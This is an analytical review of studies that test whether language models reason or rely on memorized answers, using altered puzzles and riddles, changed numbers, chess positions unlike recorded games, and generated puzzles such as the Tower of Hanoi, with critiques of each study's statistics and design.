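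Scores on the default and altered versions also rose and fell together. GPT-4's accuracy at adding two-, three- and four-digit numbers was 98.2%, 87.1% and 83.4% in base 10, and 38.6%, 32.2% and 14.6% in base 9. With altered guitar tunings, it also did better on the types of chord that it placed correctly more often in standard tuning. Models that were stronger on the default tasks were mostly stronger on the altered ones too. If models solved the default tasks purely from memory, their scores on those tasks would poorly predict their scores on the altered ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist. The evidence from longer sums is weak, though, because these are harder by any method.

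### Puzzles made trivial

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, avoided the worry about difficulty by making the altered puzzles easier than the originals. They collected 97 well-known puzzles from the web and edited each just enough to make the answer obvious. In one original, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third opens or closes every third one depending on its current state, and so on, which leaves ten lockers open. In the altered version, only the first two people walk past, so 50 lockers are left open, but Google's Gemini still answered ten.

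Another puzzle starts with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both change to the third color. Can they all end up the same color? Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. If all the chameleons were one color, the other two counts would both be zero, and so would their difference. The differences start at 2, 2 and 4, and none of these can reach zero in steps of three, so the answer is no.

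Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15. This made the numbers of purple and yellow chameleons equal, so they can pair off until all 47 are maroon. Gemini 1.5 Pro used remainders after division by three, as in the original solution, and got the wrong answer. OpenAI's o1 used the same kind of argument, found that it no longer ruled out an all-maroon ending, and correctly answered yes. But that argument doesn't show that the chameleons can reach this ending, and o1 never mentioned that they could pair off.

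All ten models did worse on the trivial versions than on the original puzzles. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 79.4% to 17.5%, GPT-4o's from 75.3% to 19.6%, and o1's from 86.7% to 59.8%. OpenAI's successor to o1, o3, had the smallest drop, from 87.6% to 74.2%. Human annotators found assumptions or steps left over from the original solution in 73 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 80 wrong answers and in 32 of o1's 39. In 22 cases, o1 gave almost exactly the solution to the original puzzle.

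These percentages overstate how often models fail on altered puzzles in general, because the puzzle writers were instructed to check that large models got each altered puzzle wrong, and to try another edit if the models got it right. The drops are good evidence that some edits cause models to fail, and the set can be used to compare models, but a random edit to a famous puzzle would probably cause fewer errors.

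The most informative part of the study is a control in which the researchers had models rewrite 64 of the altered puzzles in a new setting with the same logic. For example, the trivial altered version of the chameleon puzzle became one about 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, in which two fans of different teams both switch to the third team when they meet. If models fail on the altered puzzles because the familiar wording leads them to the old solutions, their scores should rise in the new setting. If they fail because they can't solve the problems, their scores should stay the same.

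| Model | Original puzzle | Altered puzzle | Altered puzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

Every model improved by 5 to 19 points, including the three that the table leaves out. The familiar wording therefore caused part of the failure. It may not have caused all of it, since o1 still missed four in ten of the trivial problems without the familiar story. o3 showed no drop on these 64 puzzles.

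The control is also flawed, because Malek and colleagues kept a rewritten puzzle only if the model that rewrote it could also solve it. So they selected the altered puzzles partly for being hard for models and the rewritten ones partly for being easy, which would raise scores in the new setting even if wording made no difference. GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek-R1 did none of the rewriting and still improved, but a puzzle that one model can solve is likely to be easier for the others too. A better test would keep every rewritten puzzle with the right logic, whether or not a model can solve it.

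Two other studies also found that models reuse old solutions. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, and more often than not, they kept their old reasoning when the puzzle changed. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) also tested new wording that left the old answer correct. Most models scored almost perfectly on famous probability paradoxes, but scores fell by more than 20% on average when the researchers disguised the stories without changing the probabilities. The study also reversed the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game-show contestant may switch doors after the host opens a losing one, and switching is the right choice. Several models still recommended switching in the reversed form, where it is wrong. Familiar wording thus raises a model's score when the familiar answer is right and lowers it when that answer is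 wrong, as the frequency explanation predicts.

### Changing only the numbers

Altering a puzzle's logic always leaves some doubt about whether the new version is equally hard. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) avoided this doubt in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* by changing only two numbers, neither ever above seven. In their "Alice in Wonderland" problem, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters each of her brothers has. The answer is M + 1, because each brother's sisters are Alice and her M sisters.

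A general procedure would do equally well on every version, but GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair of numbers and wrong almost every time with another, over 60 attempts at each. This happened whether the prompt asked for careful thought or for the answer alone. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which averaged 59% and 51%, had similar swings, and most other models rarely found the answer. The models could do the separate steps, though, and did well with every pair of numbers when asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, or how many girls there are in total.

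These swings are strong evidence that GPT-4 wasn't using a general procedure on this problem. They are weaker evidence for the frequency explanation, because numbers up to seven are all very common and the researchers did not count how often particular combinations appear in training text. Some other accident of training could make one pair of numbers easier than another.

Events after publication fit the frequency explanation better. The problem became public in May 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month later. The new model solved the original problem with every number pair, as well as a version with Bob in place of Alice, but it did badly on an unpublished version with both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected contamination and showed that it could have this effect by training a small Llama model on examples of the original problem. The Llama model's accuracy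 rose from near zero to near perfect on most versions of the original, but it still did poorly on the one with both children.

Reasoning models did better on this but were still unreliable. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% on a version about friends instead of siblings, and its accuracy varied widely depending on the pair of numbers used. It scored 97% on a standard collection of much harder competition problems. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on three versions, and their accuracy varied much less with the numbers. The researchers can't rule out that OpenAI's training data contained similar problems.

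The most widely quoted study of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), in which Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and generated 50 new sets with different names and numbers. They reported that scores varied from set to set and fell when the numbers changed, and that adding an irrelevant remark to a problem lowered scores by up to 65%. According to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, people still often refer to the paper, although the models in it date from 2024.

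The evidence about changed numbers is weaker than its fame suggests. For most models, Mirzadeh and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the 50 new scores and the score on the original 100 problems, but their test treated the original score as exact. A model whose true accuracy is 90% will typically score about three points too high or too low on 100 problems by chance. *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, a statistical critique, used their paper as its main example of such gaps in analysis, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critique's assumptions. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the test on open models and found a significant effect in 40% of them. Some models' scores on the original problems also differed by up to 22 points from those Mirzadeh and colleagues reported, probably because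 the developers had since updated the models.

When a model's score drops after the numbers in a problem change, it may have recited the old answers or made other mistakes. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, counted how often models gave the old answer. They took school problems that open models had solved without writing any steps, and changed one number in each. In English, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, gave the original answer to 32% of the edited problems when it had to answer at once, and to 20% when it could write out its reasoning. Both figures overstate recitation, because about a tenth of the edits left the answer unchanged. When the researchers rephrased the problems but kept the numbers, the model solved 81% without written steps and 99% with them. So it recited some answers, but it seems to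 have worked out most of them.

### People also answer the familiar question

Psychologists can reply that people make similar mistakes. When an experimenter asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer two, although they know the ark was Noah's. Nobody concludes from this that they can't tell Moses from Noah. On this view, an old answer to an altered puzzle is evidence of a bias toward familiar answers, and the model may still have a procedure for finding the new one.

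One of Malek and colleagues' puzzles is an altered version of a question about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. The original asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, although two things together can never be more likely than one of them alone. The altered version states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in that movement. Although the puzzle had already given the answer, o1 explained the well-known fallacy, including why people fall for it, and chose the bank teller.

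The reply is sound but incomplete, because a pull toward the familiar does not prove that the model has an underlying procedure. That requires separate evidence that the model can do the task. GPT-4's 88.4% in base 9 after sixteen examples is such evidence, as are the higher scores on the trivial puzzles in new settings. The reply is less helpful for the puzzle about Alice's brothers and sisters, where GPT-4 failed on some number pairs but not others, although the wording was equally familiar.

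Wu and colleagues distinguish competence from performance. They accept that people might also do worse in an unfamiliar base if they had little time, but expect that people could adapt if they had enough. They did not test this. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested people on 30 riddles from the web and 30 altered versions that need no trick. In one of the original riddles, the question is how a cowboy can ride into town on Sunday, stay one night and ride out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is simply that Monday is the day after Sunday.

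Nine models each attempted all 60 riddles ten times, and 100 people each attempted six. The models were much better at the original riddles, and the people were much better at the altered ones.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
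| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

People looked for a trick in 11.6% of their answers to the altered riddles, while the average model did so in 49.7%, about four times as often. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception. It looked for a trick in only about 3% of cases and beat the human average on both kinds of riddle.

Fascendini and colleagues also linked the errors to memorization. They gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, and all nine models could complete "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears", whose answer is an echo. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving the original were 43% higher and its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower. Of the altered-puzzle studies covered here, this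 one comes closest to testing the frequency explanation item by item, because how well a model can recite a riddle depends largely on how often the riddle appears in its training text. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered the riddles as well as any other model and could still read the altered ones correctly.

The comparison with people is unfair to the models in two ways. First, the people mostly didn't know the riddles, and the researchers dropped the few trials in which they did. They therefore had no memorized answer to mislead them, only the general look of a riddle. People who know the cowboy riddle by heart might well answer with the horse's name, and a fair test would recruit them. Second, the people had unlimited time, while the models had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation. The researchers say that no model ran in its reasoning mode, but they left Gemini 3.1 Pro on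 its default settings. It may have reasoned before answering, since Google did not let users switch off the chain of thought in its predecessor. Reasoning would not fully explain its score, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, got only 47% of the altered riddles right.

Expecting a trick can also be sensible. Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that questions in the form of a riddle nearly always need an inventive answer, so a model can reasonably look for one. They reply that the model has still failed to check whether this question needs one. But "How is this possible?" is a strange thing to ask about a man who arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday, and a reader might assume that the questioner had misremembered the riddle. Someone who makes a small slip in a famous puzzle usually wants the famous answer. Researchers could measure how many of the errors come from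 this assumption by telling the models that the wording is deliberate.

### Easy questions for the models of late 2026

The newest models in these altered-puzzle tests date from earlier in 2026. Later models have scores on other tests of easy questions. Those tests measure whether models still make elementary mistakes, but not how strongly memorized answers influence them. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions, including trick questions, that people can answer without special knowledge. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The test's makers have crossed out a statement on its website that people outperformed every model.

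*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 very easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. If a model's success depended on particular wordings, the model should often solve some variants in a family and miss others. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get all four variants right. The best of them reached 92.4%, and *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

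Most of that difference is arithmetic. A model that makes random errors on 3% of questions will get all four members of a family right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The best models' results are close to what random errors would produce, and show little sign that the models can handle one variant but not the next. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers were on questions that tested visual perception, such as counting objects in a picture, where familiar text is unlikely to be the cause.

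## Chess positions unlike any in recorded games

An altered riddle still resembles the original, so a model can give the familiar answer. A chess position with randomly placed pieces has no familiar answer, but the same rules apply. A model that applies the rules by general computation should make legal moves on any board. If its play depends on having seen similar positions, it should make more illegal moves as the positions become less familiar.

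Chess also lets researchers estimate how familiar a position is to a model without seeing the company's training text, because public databases contain millions of games. Players have repeated the popular openings many thousands of times, but the possible continuations multiply so quickly that most games soon reach a position nobody has recorded. *Trapped in the Past?* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) compares a model's play in familiar and unfamiliar positions.

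### Three sets of 500 positions

The common positions each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between masters. To make the random-move positions, the researchers played ten random legal moves for each side from the starting position and discarded any result that was in the database. These boards still have most of their pieces and look roughly like an early stage of a game. For the scattered positions, they put ten pieces per side on random squares, rejecting arrangements that the rules don't allow. They chose ten because, in 50 games they simulated, the positions missing from the database had about 20 pieces on average.

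Each model received a position as a line of text that lists the pieces row by row, and had to name the best move. The researchers measured the quality of the move with a chess engine, Stockfish:

centipawn loss = max(0, evaluation before the move − evaluation after it)

A centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn. If Stockfish rates a player as half a pawn ahead before a move and a full pawn behind after it, the move has a loss of 150 centipawns. A loss below 10 means the move was about as good as Stockfish's choice, and a loss well above 100 means it was a blunder. Pleiss and colleagues gave illegal moves a loss of 1,000, the same as losing by checkmate.

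Average loss is hard to compare between sets of positions because it depends on how much a bad move loses. In a quiet opening, most sensible moves lose little. When the pieces are scattered, a player may have one good move and twenty that lose a queen, so a high loss there may not come from unfamiliarity. Illegal moves are a cleaner measure because checking legality requires no strategic judgment. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which chess players had to detect a kind of check on boards that used letters instead of the usual symbols. The letters slowed the players down, but both experts and novices still made errors less than 1% of the time.

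### How often the models broke the rules

The models wrote every move in two notations, the one that players use ("Nf3") and one that gives the starting and ending squares ("g1f3"). The table shows how often the move in the second notation was illegal.

| Model | Common positions | Random-move positions | Scattered positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
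| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

In the players' notation, every GPT model with little or no reasoning made illegal moves in at least 70% of the scattered positions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made them in 51.6% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 72.0%, but both made them in at most 2.2% of the common positions. Models from all three companies thus made illegal moves more often in the scattered positions, as the frequency explanation predicts.

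However, the scattered positions exaggerate the effect, because the player to move is in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the common positions and 3.4% of the random-move ones. A player in check must end the threat to the king immediately, which rules out most moves that would otherwise be legal. Positions with a check accounted for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on scattered boards, depending on the model. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of the scattered positions with a check and 0.9% of those without.

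Pleiss and colleagues argue that judging legality is no harder on a scattered board, since the rules are the same. But a player in check has to find the attacker and a move that deals with it, while a player who isn't in check can often move a piece in its usual way without looking at the king. A general procedure with some risk of error at each step would therefore also break the rules more often in the scattered set. Check can't explain the whole difference, because GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves also rose among positions without a check, from 32.7% in the random-move set to 51.7% in the scattered set.

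The random-move positions allow a fairer comparison because they have almost as many pieces as the common positions, few checks, and slightly more legal moves (31 on average, compared with 26). Legality should be about equally easy to judge in both sets, yet with minimal reasoning, GPT-5's rate of illegal moves rose from 3% in the common positions to 21% in the random-move positions. This is good evidence that its ability to follow the rules depended on familiar positions. With moderate reasoning, it made no illegal moves in either set, but it used about 11,800 tokens on the random-move positions, compared with 3,400 on the common ones. Similarly, o1 wrote longer chains of thought for rare ciphers that it could still decode.

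Some of the illegal moves may come from misreading the board. The text for a common opening probably splits into tokens that often appear together in training, while the text for a scattered position may split into unfamiliar fragments. Pleiss and colleagues consider this possibility and count it as further evidence that models depend on familiar patterns. That seems a fair description of the models' behavior, but a model that misreads the board may still be able to apply the rules to a board it has read correctly. Listing the contents of each square separately would show how much of the problem comes from misreading.

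### Two ways to measure the gap

Reasoning improved GPT-5's play in all three sets, but Pleiss and colleagues concluded that it mostly helps a model use what it has already learned, and suggested that a chain of thought works like a better search of memory. Whether their figures support this depends on how we compare the losses. The paper gives the losses at moderate effort, and we can calculate those at minimal effort from the percentage improvements it reports.

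| Average centipawn loss of GPT-5 | Minimal reasoning | Moderate reasoning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common positions | 51.5 | 11.7 | 39.8 |
| Scattered positions | 872.6 | 298.8 | 573.8 |
| Scattered divided by common | 17 | 25 | |
| Scattered minus common | 821 | 287 | |

Reasoning removed 77% of the loss on familiar boards and 66% on scattered ones, so the ratio of the loss on scattered boards to the loss on familiar ones rose from about 17 to about 25. This supports the view that reasoning amplifies what a model has learned from common positions. But the difference between the two losses shrank by almost two-thirds, because the loss fell 14 times as much on scattered boards. That supports the view that reasoning helps most where there is nothing to remember. The first version of the paper defined the generalization gap as the difference, and the revised version defines it as the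 ratio.

The ratio is very sensitive to small changes in the loss in common positions. If GPT-5's loss there had stayed at 51.5 while its loss on scattered boards fell to 298.8, the ratio would have dropped to about 6. It rose only because the loss in common positions also fell, by 40 centipawns per move. The score of 1,000 for illegal moves also limits the ratio, because it caps the average loss. With a loss of 51.5 in common positions at minimal effort, the ratio couldn't have exceeded about 19, however badly GPT-5 played on scattered boards.

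The difference also has a weakness. A player can lose more centipawns on a scattered board, so a larger reduction in that loss doesn't necessarily mean a larger improvement in skill.

Leaving out illegal moves removes the ceiling. In the square-to-square notation, GPT-5's average loss on legal moves was 26.3 in common positions and 537.2 in scattered ones at minimal effort, and 9.3 and 185.8 at moderate effort. The loss was about 20 times higher in scattered positions at both settings, so the relative gap no longer widens with more effort. But this comparison probably understates how much reasoning helps in scattered positions. The moderate-effort average covers 88% of those positions, while the minimal-effort average covers only the 35% where the model found a legal move, which may well have been the easier ones.

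The same choice of measure affects a claim about efficiency. Pleiss and colleagues report that the relative improvement per reasoning token was almost nine times as large in common positions as in scattered ones, where GPT-5 used about five times as many tokens. The result reverses when improvement is measured in centipawns, because a thousand tokens reduced the loss by about 12 centipawns in common positions and 34 in scattered ones.

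Neither measure can show whether a chain of thought retrieves memories or computes, but the counts of illegal moves are more helpful. When GPT-5 reasoned, its share of legal moves on scattered boards rose from 35% to 88%, and it can hardly have remembered those boards. It must have remembered how the pieces move, but it applied those rules to boards that nobody had recorded, as a general procedure would. It still applied them unreliably to checks.

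According to the paper, play on scattered boards also falls to the level of random moves. This was true of GPT-5 at low reasoning effort. Its legal moves in common positions did only about a quarter as much damage as a random legal move, but on scattered boards they were no better than random. With moderate reasoning, the damage on scattered boards fell by 65%, so GPT-5 was probably no longer playing at random.

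A forecast in the first version of the paper has the same limitation. In random-move positions, the loss on legal moves fell by 35.2% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and by 10.8% from GPT-4o to GPT-5, so the second improvement was about 0.31 times the first. If each later improvement shrank by the same factor, the next two would be 3.3% and 1.0%, and progress would nearly stop. The researchers advised caution because the trend rests on only two steps. The forecast also uses GPT-5 at minimal effort, and moderate effort cut the same model's loss in these positions by 76%.

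### Whether scattered boards are harder for everyone

Pleiss and colleagues did not test people on their positions. They accept that human players might also choose weaker moves on scattered boards, since chess experts rely on recognizing familiar groups of pieces. They also accept that their design is observational. They didn't vary how often a model had seen a position while keeping everything else the same, and the three sets of positions differ in material, game phase and number of legal moves as well as familiarity.

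The results for a specialized engine are a partial substitute for human scores. Leela Chess Zero learned chess by playing against itself, and it searches through possible moves. With two seconds per position, its average loss rose from 3.91 centipawns in common positions to 53.73 in scattered ones, or about 14 times as much. An engine trained without text therefore shows more than half of the ratio that GPT-5 shows with reasoning. In absolute terms, however, the engine's loss rose by only 50 centipawns, compared with 287 for GPT-5, which leaves most of GPT-5's gap unexplained.

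The engine isn't a perfect control, because scattered boards are also unlike the positions in its own games. Its higher loss on them could come from difficulty, unfamiliarity or both. Still, because the engine also does worse on these boards, GPT-5's 25-fold gap can't be attributed entirely to what is common in text.

### Chess960 and other unusual boards

Researchers can be sure that a position is new to a model if they train the model themselves. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network with 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish's moves. The network has the same basic design as a language model but learned only from chess positions. They started with about 528 million positions and removed every board on which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, such as three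 white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same color.

The network made legal moves every time on ordinary test positions and about 97% of the time on the kinds of board removed from its training data. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, it still made legal moves 90.2% of the time, but it chose Stockfish's top move only 2% of the time. Its ability to make legal moves thus extended much further beyond the training data than its ability to play well. On unfamiliar puzzles, all of its illegal moves involved pinned pieces, which a player can't move without exposing the king to attack. Like GPT-5, it mostly followed the rules for how each piece moves but made mistakes about the king's safety.

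Success on new boards still depends on which positions a network was trained on. A much smaller network in Tang's *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) made legal moves in 98.5% of puzzle positions after training on puzzles and in 28.3% after training on engine games, though the engine-game training set was also far smaller.

Pleiss and colleagues argue that nobody can construct positions that are rare in recorded games but otherwise like common ones. Chess960 comes close to providing them. In this variant, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, the same for both sides, and the rules hardly change. Players have their usual material but can't use the openings they have memorized.

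Mészáros and colleagues entered their network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. On the website Lichess, where it played people and other programs, its ratings were almost the same, 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960, though they aren't strictly comparable because the opponents differed. The researchers suggest that Stockfish loses no strength in Chess960 because it searches for a move in either game, whereas people also lose the help of memorized openings. If they are right, human players have a familiarity gap too, about the same size as the network's.

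Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) is the closest test of language models on such positions that also has human scores. Its 100 positions come from games that start with six random moves by each side, and each has a single best move. Five players, rated 1700 to 2400, each tried 20 of the puzzles and found the best move in 40% to 75% of them. When Epoch AI published the test in December 2025, no leading model had reached 40% on the full set, where models score slightly higher than on the sample that people tried. Strong players also find the puzzles hard, so a model's mistakes on them aren't evidence that it lacks a general method. Measuring the effect of familiarity would require a matching set from common openings, which Epoch AI doesn't have.

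Language models have since become much better at chess overall. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), only the strongest reasoning models could consistently beat an opponent that moved at random, and o3 at low effort had a beginner's rating of 758. The best models of late 2026 play whole games at the level of a good club player and rarely attempt an illegal move. Most games soon reach positions that aren't in the records, so these models must be following the rules on many boards they have never seen. However, skill in whole games is weak evidence of skill on scattered boards, and the newest GPT model tested on those dates from August 2025 and ran at moderate effort. To find out whether newer models still have its trouble with checks, researchers could give them scattered positions with and without a check at full effort, and ask people to play the same boards.

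## Generated puzzles and the speed of improvement

Researchers can generate puzzles with a program instead of relying on published ones. There are about 6.7 × 10^21 completed Sudoku grids, for example, far more than any training text could contain. A program can also make a puzzle larger without changing its rules. If a model uses general computation, it should do equally well on famous and obscure puzzles that need the same number of steps. The frequency explanation predicts that it will do better on the famous ones.

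Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used such puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* because they distrusted published tests. They noted that models did worse on the 2025 edition of an American mathematics competition than on the 2024 edition, although people did better on the 2025 edition. The older questions may have leaked into the models' training text.

### Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing

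In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles were Checker Jumping, in which two rows of checkers swap places, and Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

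Shojaee and colleagues gave these puzzles to several reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each size. On every puzzle, accuracy fell as the size grew, eventually to about zero. The chains of thought grew longer with puzzle size until the models were close to failing, then became shorter, although the models mostly had plenty of tokens left.

The number of moves did not predict which puzzle a model would fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but it couldn't get three pairs across the river, which takes 11. With ten disks, its first mistake often came around move 100, while in River Crossing it made only about four correct moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, so the models had probably seen few of them. In *A Knockout Blow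 for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the results as support for the broader claim that neural networks generalize within the range of their training data and tend to break down outside it.

The Apple researchers did not count how often either puzzle appears in training text, and the puzzles differ in how they are solved as well as in how well known they are. A player can solve the tower by moving the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction, and making the only other legal move in between. River Crossing has no such rule for small boats, so the player has to search for a safe sequence. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), a reply whose first listed author is Anthropic's model Claude Opus, makes this objection. Shojaee and colleagues answer, correctly, that there are far fewer possible sequences of 11 crossings than of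 255 tower moves, but a player who knows the rule for the tower doesn't have to search through its sequences.

The models' failures on larger towers don't fit the rarity explanation well either. The puzzle is a standard programming exercise, and Shojaee and colleagues even put the solution method in the prompt. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same size, and the same happened with Checker Jumping, so the models' trouble must have been in applying the method.

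### Impossible crossings and output limits

Opus and Lawsen also found that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people. The first version of the Apple paper counted every answer to these puzzles as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them from the revised version and pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs.

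Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river crossings. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-person boat and had the most trouble with five pairs in a three-person boat. It also did well with a two-person boat, which the Apple team had used for three pairs.

Rarity can't explain this pattern, since puzzles with 100 pairs must be rarer in training text than puzzles with five. The size of the boat is a better explanation. If the boat holds four people, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring it back, so no actor is ever without their agent. Repeating this takes 100 pairs across in 197 trips. There is no such routine for five pairs with a boat that holds three. Gemini's success with 100 pairs is therefore good evidence that it could follow a long routine, but weak evidence that it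 could search for a solution.

Opus and Lawsen blamed the models' failures on the tower puzzle on limits on output length. A model that rewrites its whole list of moves after every move, at about five tokens per move, needs about 5 × (2^N − 1)² tokens for N disks. Eight disks would take about 325,000, far more than the 64,000 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use. But the answer only had to list each move once, and the prompt asked for a full list with each solution the model considered, not after every move. One list takes about 1,300 tokens for eight disks and about 20,000 for twelve, the largest tower in the revised paper. With eight disks, the models also made their first mistake around move 40, well before the end of the list.

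Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time and putting the resulting position in the next prompt. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks, so output limits were not the only cause. However, the model must still get the same number of moves right when the task is split. Splitting also adds work, because the model has to infer from each new position how far through the solution it is.

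Opus and Lawsen got much better results by asking for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. Several models wrote correct programs, although there were too few trials for a reliable success rate. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data. They are probably right, and frequency may well explain why the models can write the program, but it doesn't explain why the same models could not carry out the program's steps for eight disks.

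### A slip or a missing method

If a model knows the method but gets each move wrong with probability e, its chance of getting n moves right in a row is

P(success) = (1 − e)^n

For the tower, error rates of 1% and 0.1% per move give very different results.

| Disks | Moves | Success if e = 1% | Success if e = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
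| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% |

The number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk, so a small, constant risk of error per move can make accuracy appear to collapse suddenly as towers get taller. A model with the higher error rate has learned the method as well as a model with the lower one, but it would score close to zero on eight-disk towers.

The formula also helps to distinguish slips from a missing method. If the error rate e is constant, the first mistake comes after 1/e moves on average, so a first mistake around move 100 suggests a rate of about 1%. In River Crossing, a first mistake at move 5 suggests a rate of 20%, which would leave about a 9% chance of completing the 11 crossings. That rate is too high for slips, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet apparently had no reliable way to choose the next boatload, possibly because the search was difficult or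 because it lacked examples.

Slips don't fully explain the tower results. Marcus puts Claude's accuracy at below 80% with seven disks and almost zero with eight. If the risk of a slip were the same on every move, adding a disk would roughly square the success rate, because it roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that solved 75% of seven-disk towers would still solve about 56% of eight-disk ones. A constant risk also wouldn't explain why Claude made its first mistake earlier with twelve disks than with ten. Part of the drop may come from models stopping before they finish. Opus and Lawsen cite a replication in which a model stopped early and wrote that it was keeping the answer short.

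The computer scientist Yann LeCun has used the same formula to argue that language models can't produce long, fully correct outputs, because the chance of success shrinks exponentially with length. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. A model that checks its work can recover. If it makes an error on 1% of moves but corrects nine out of ten of those errors, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its success rate on eight-disk towers rises from 8% to 77%. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore produce a large jump in a test score without any new method.

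### Pencil puzzles

Members of puzz.link, a Japanese puzzle community, share logic puzzles and consider it rude to post the solutions. People design most of these puzzles, but the answers are about as unlikely to be in training text as those of program-generated puzzles. Waugh (2026), in *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, tested 51 models on 300 of these puzzles, 15 from each of 20 kinds. Every puzzle has exactly one solution.

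Models released before late 2024 solved almost none of the puzzles. Scores began to rise steeply in late 2025, and when Waugh published the test in March 2026, the best models solved about 27% in a single reply. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.33% with reasoning turned off and 27% at its highest setting, even though 35% of its requests at that setting failed without returning an answer. On 84 of the puzzles, its score rose from 20.2% in a single reply to 56% when it could make one move at a time and ask a checking program which rule it had broken. GPT-5.2 had the same training in each case, so differences in its training text can't explain these gains.

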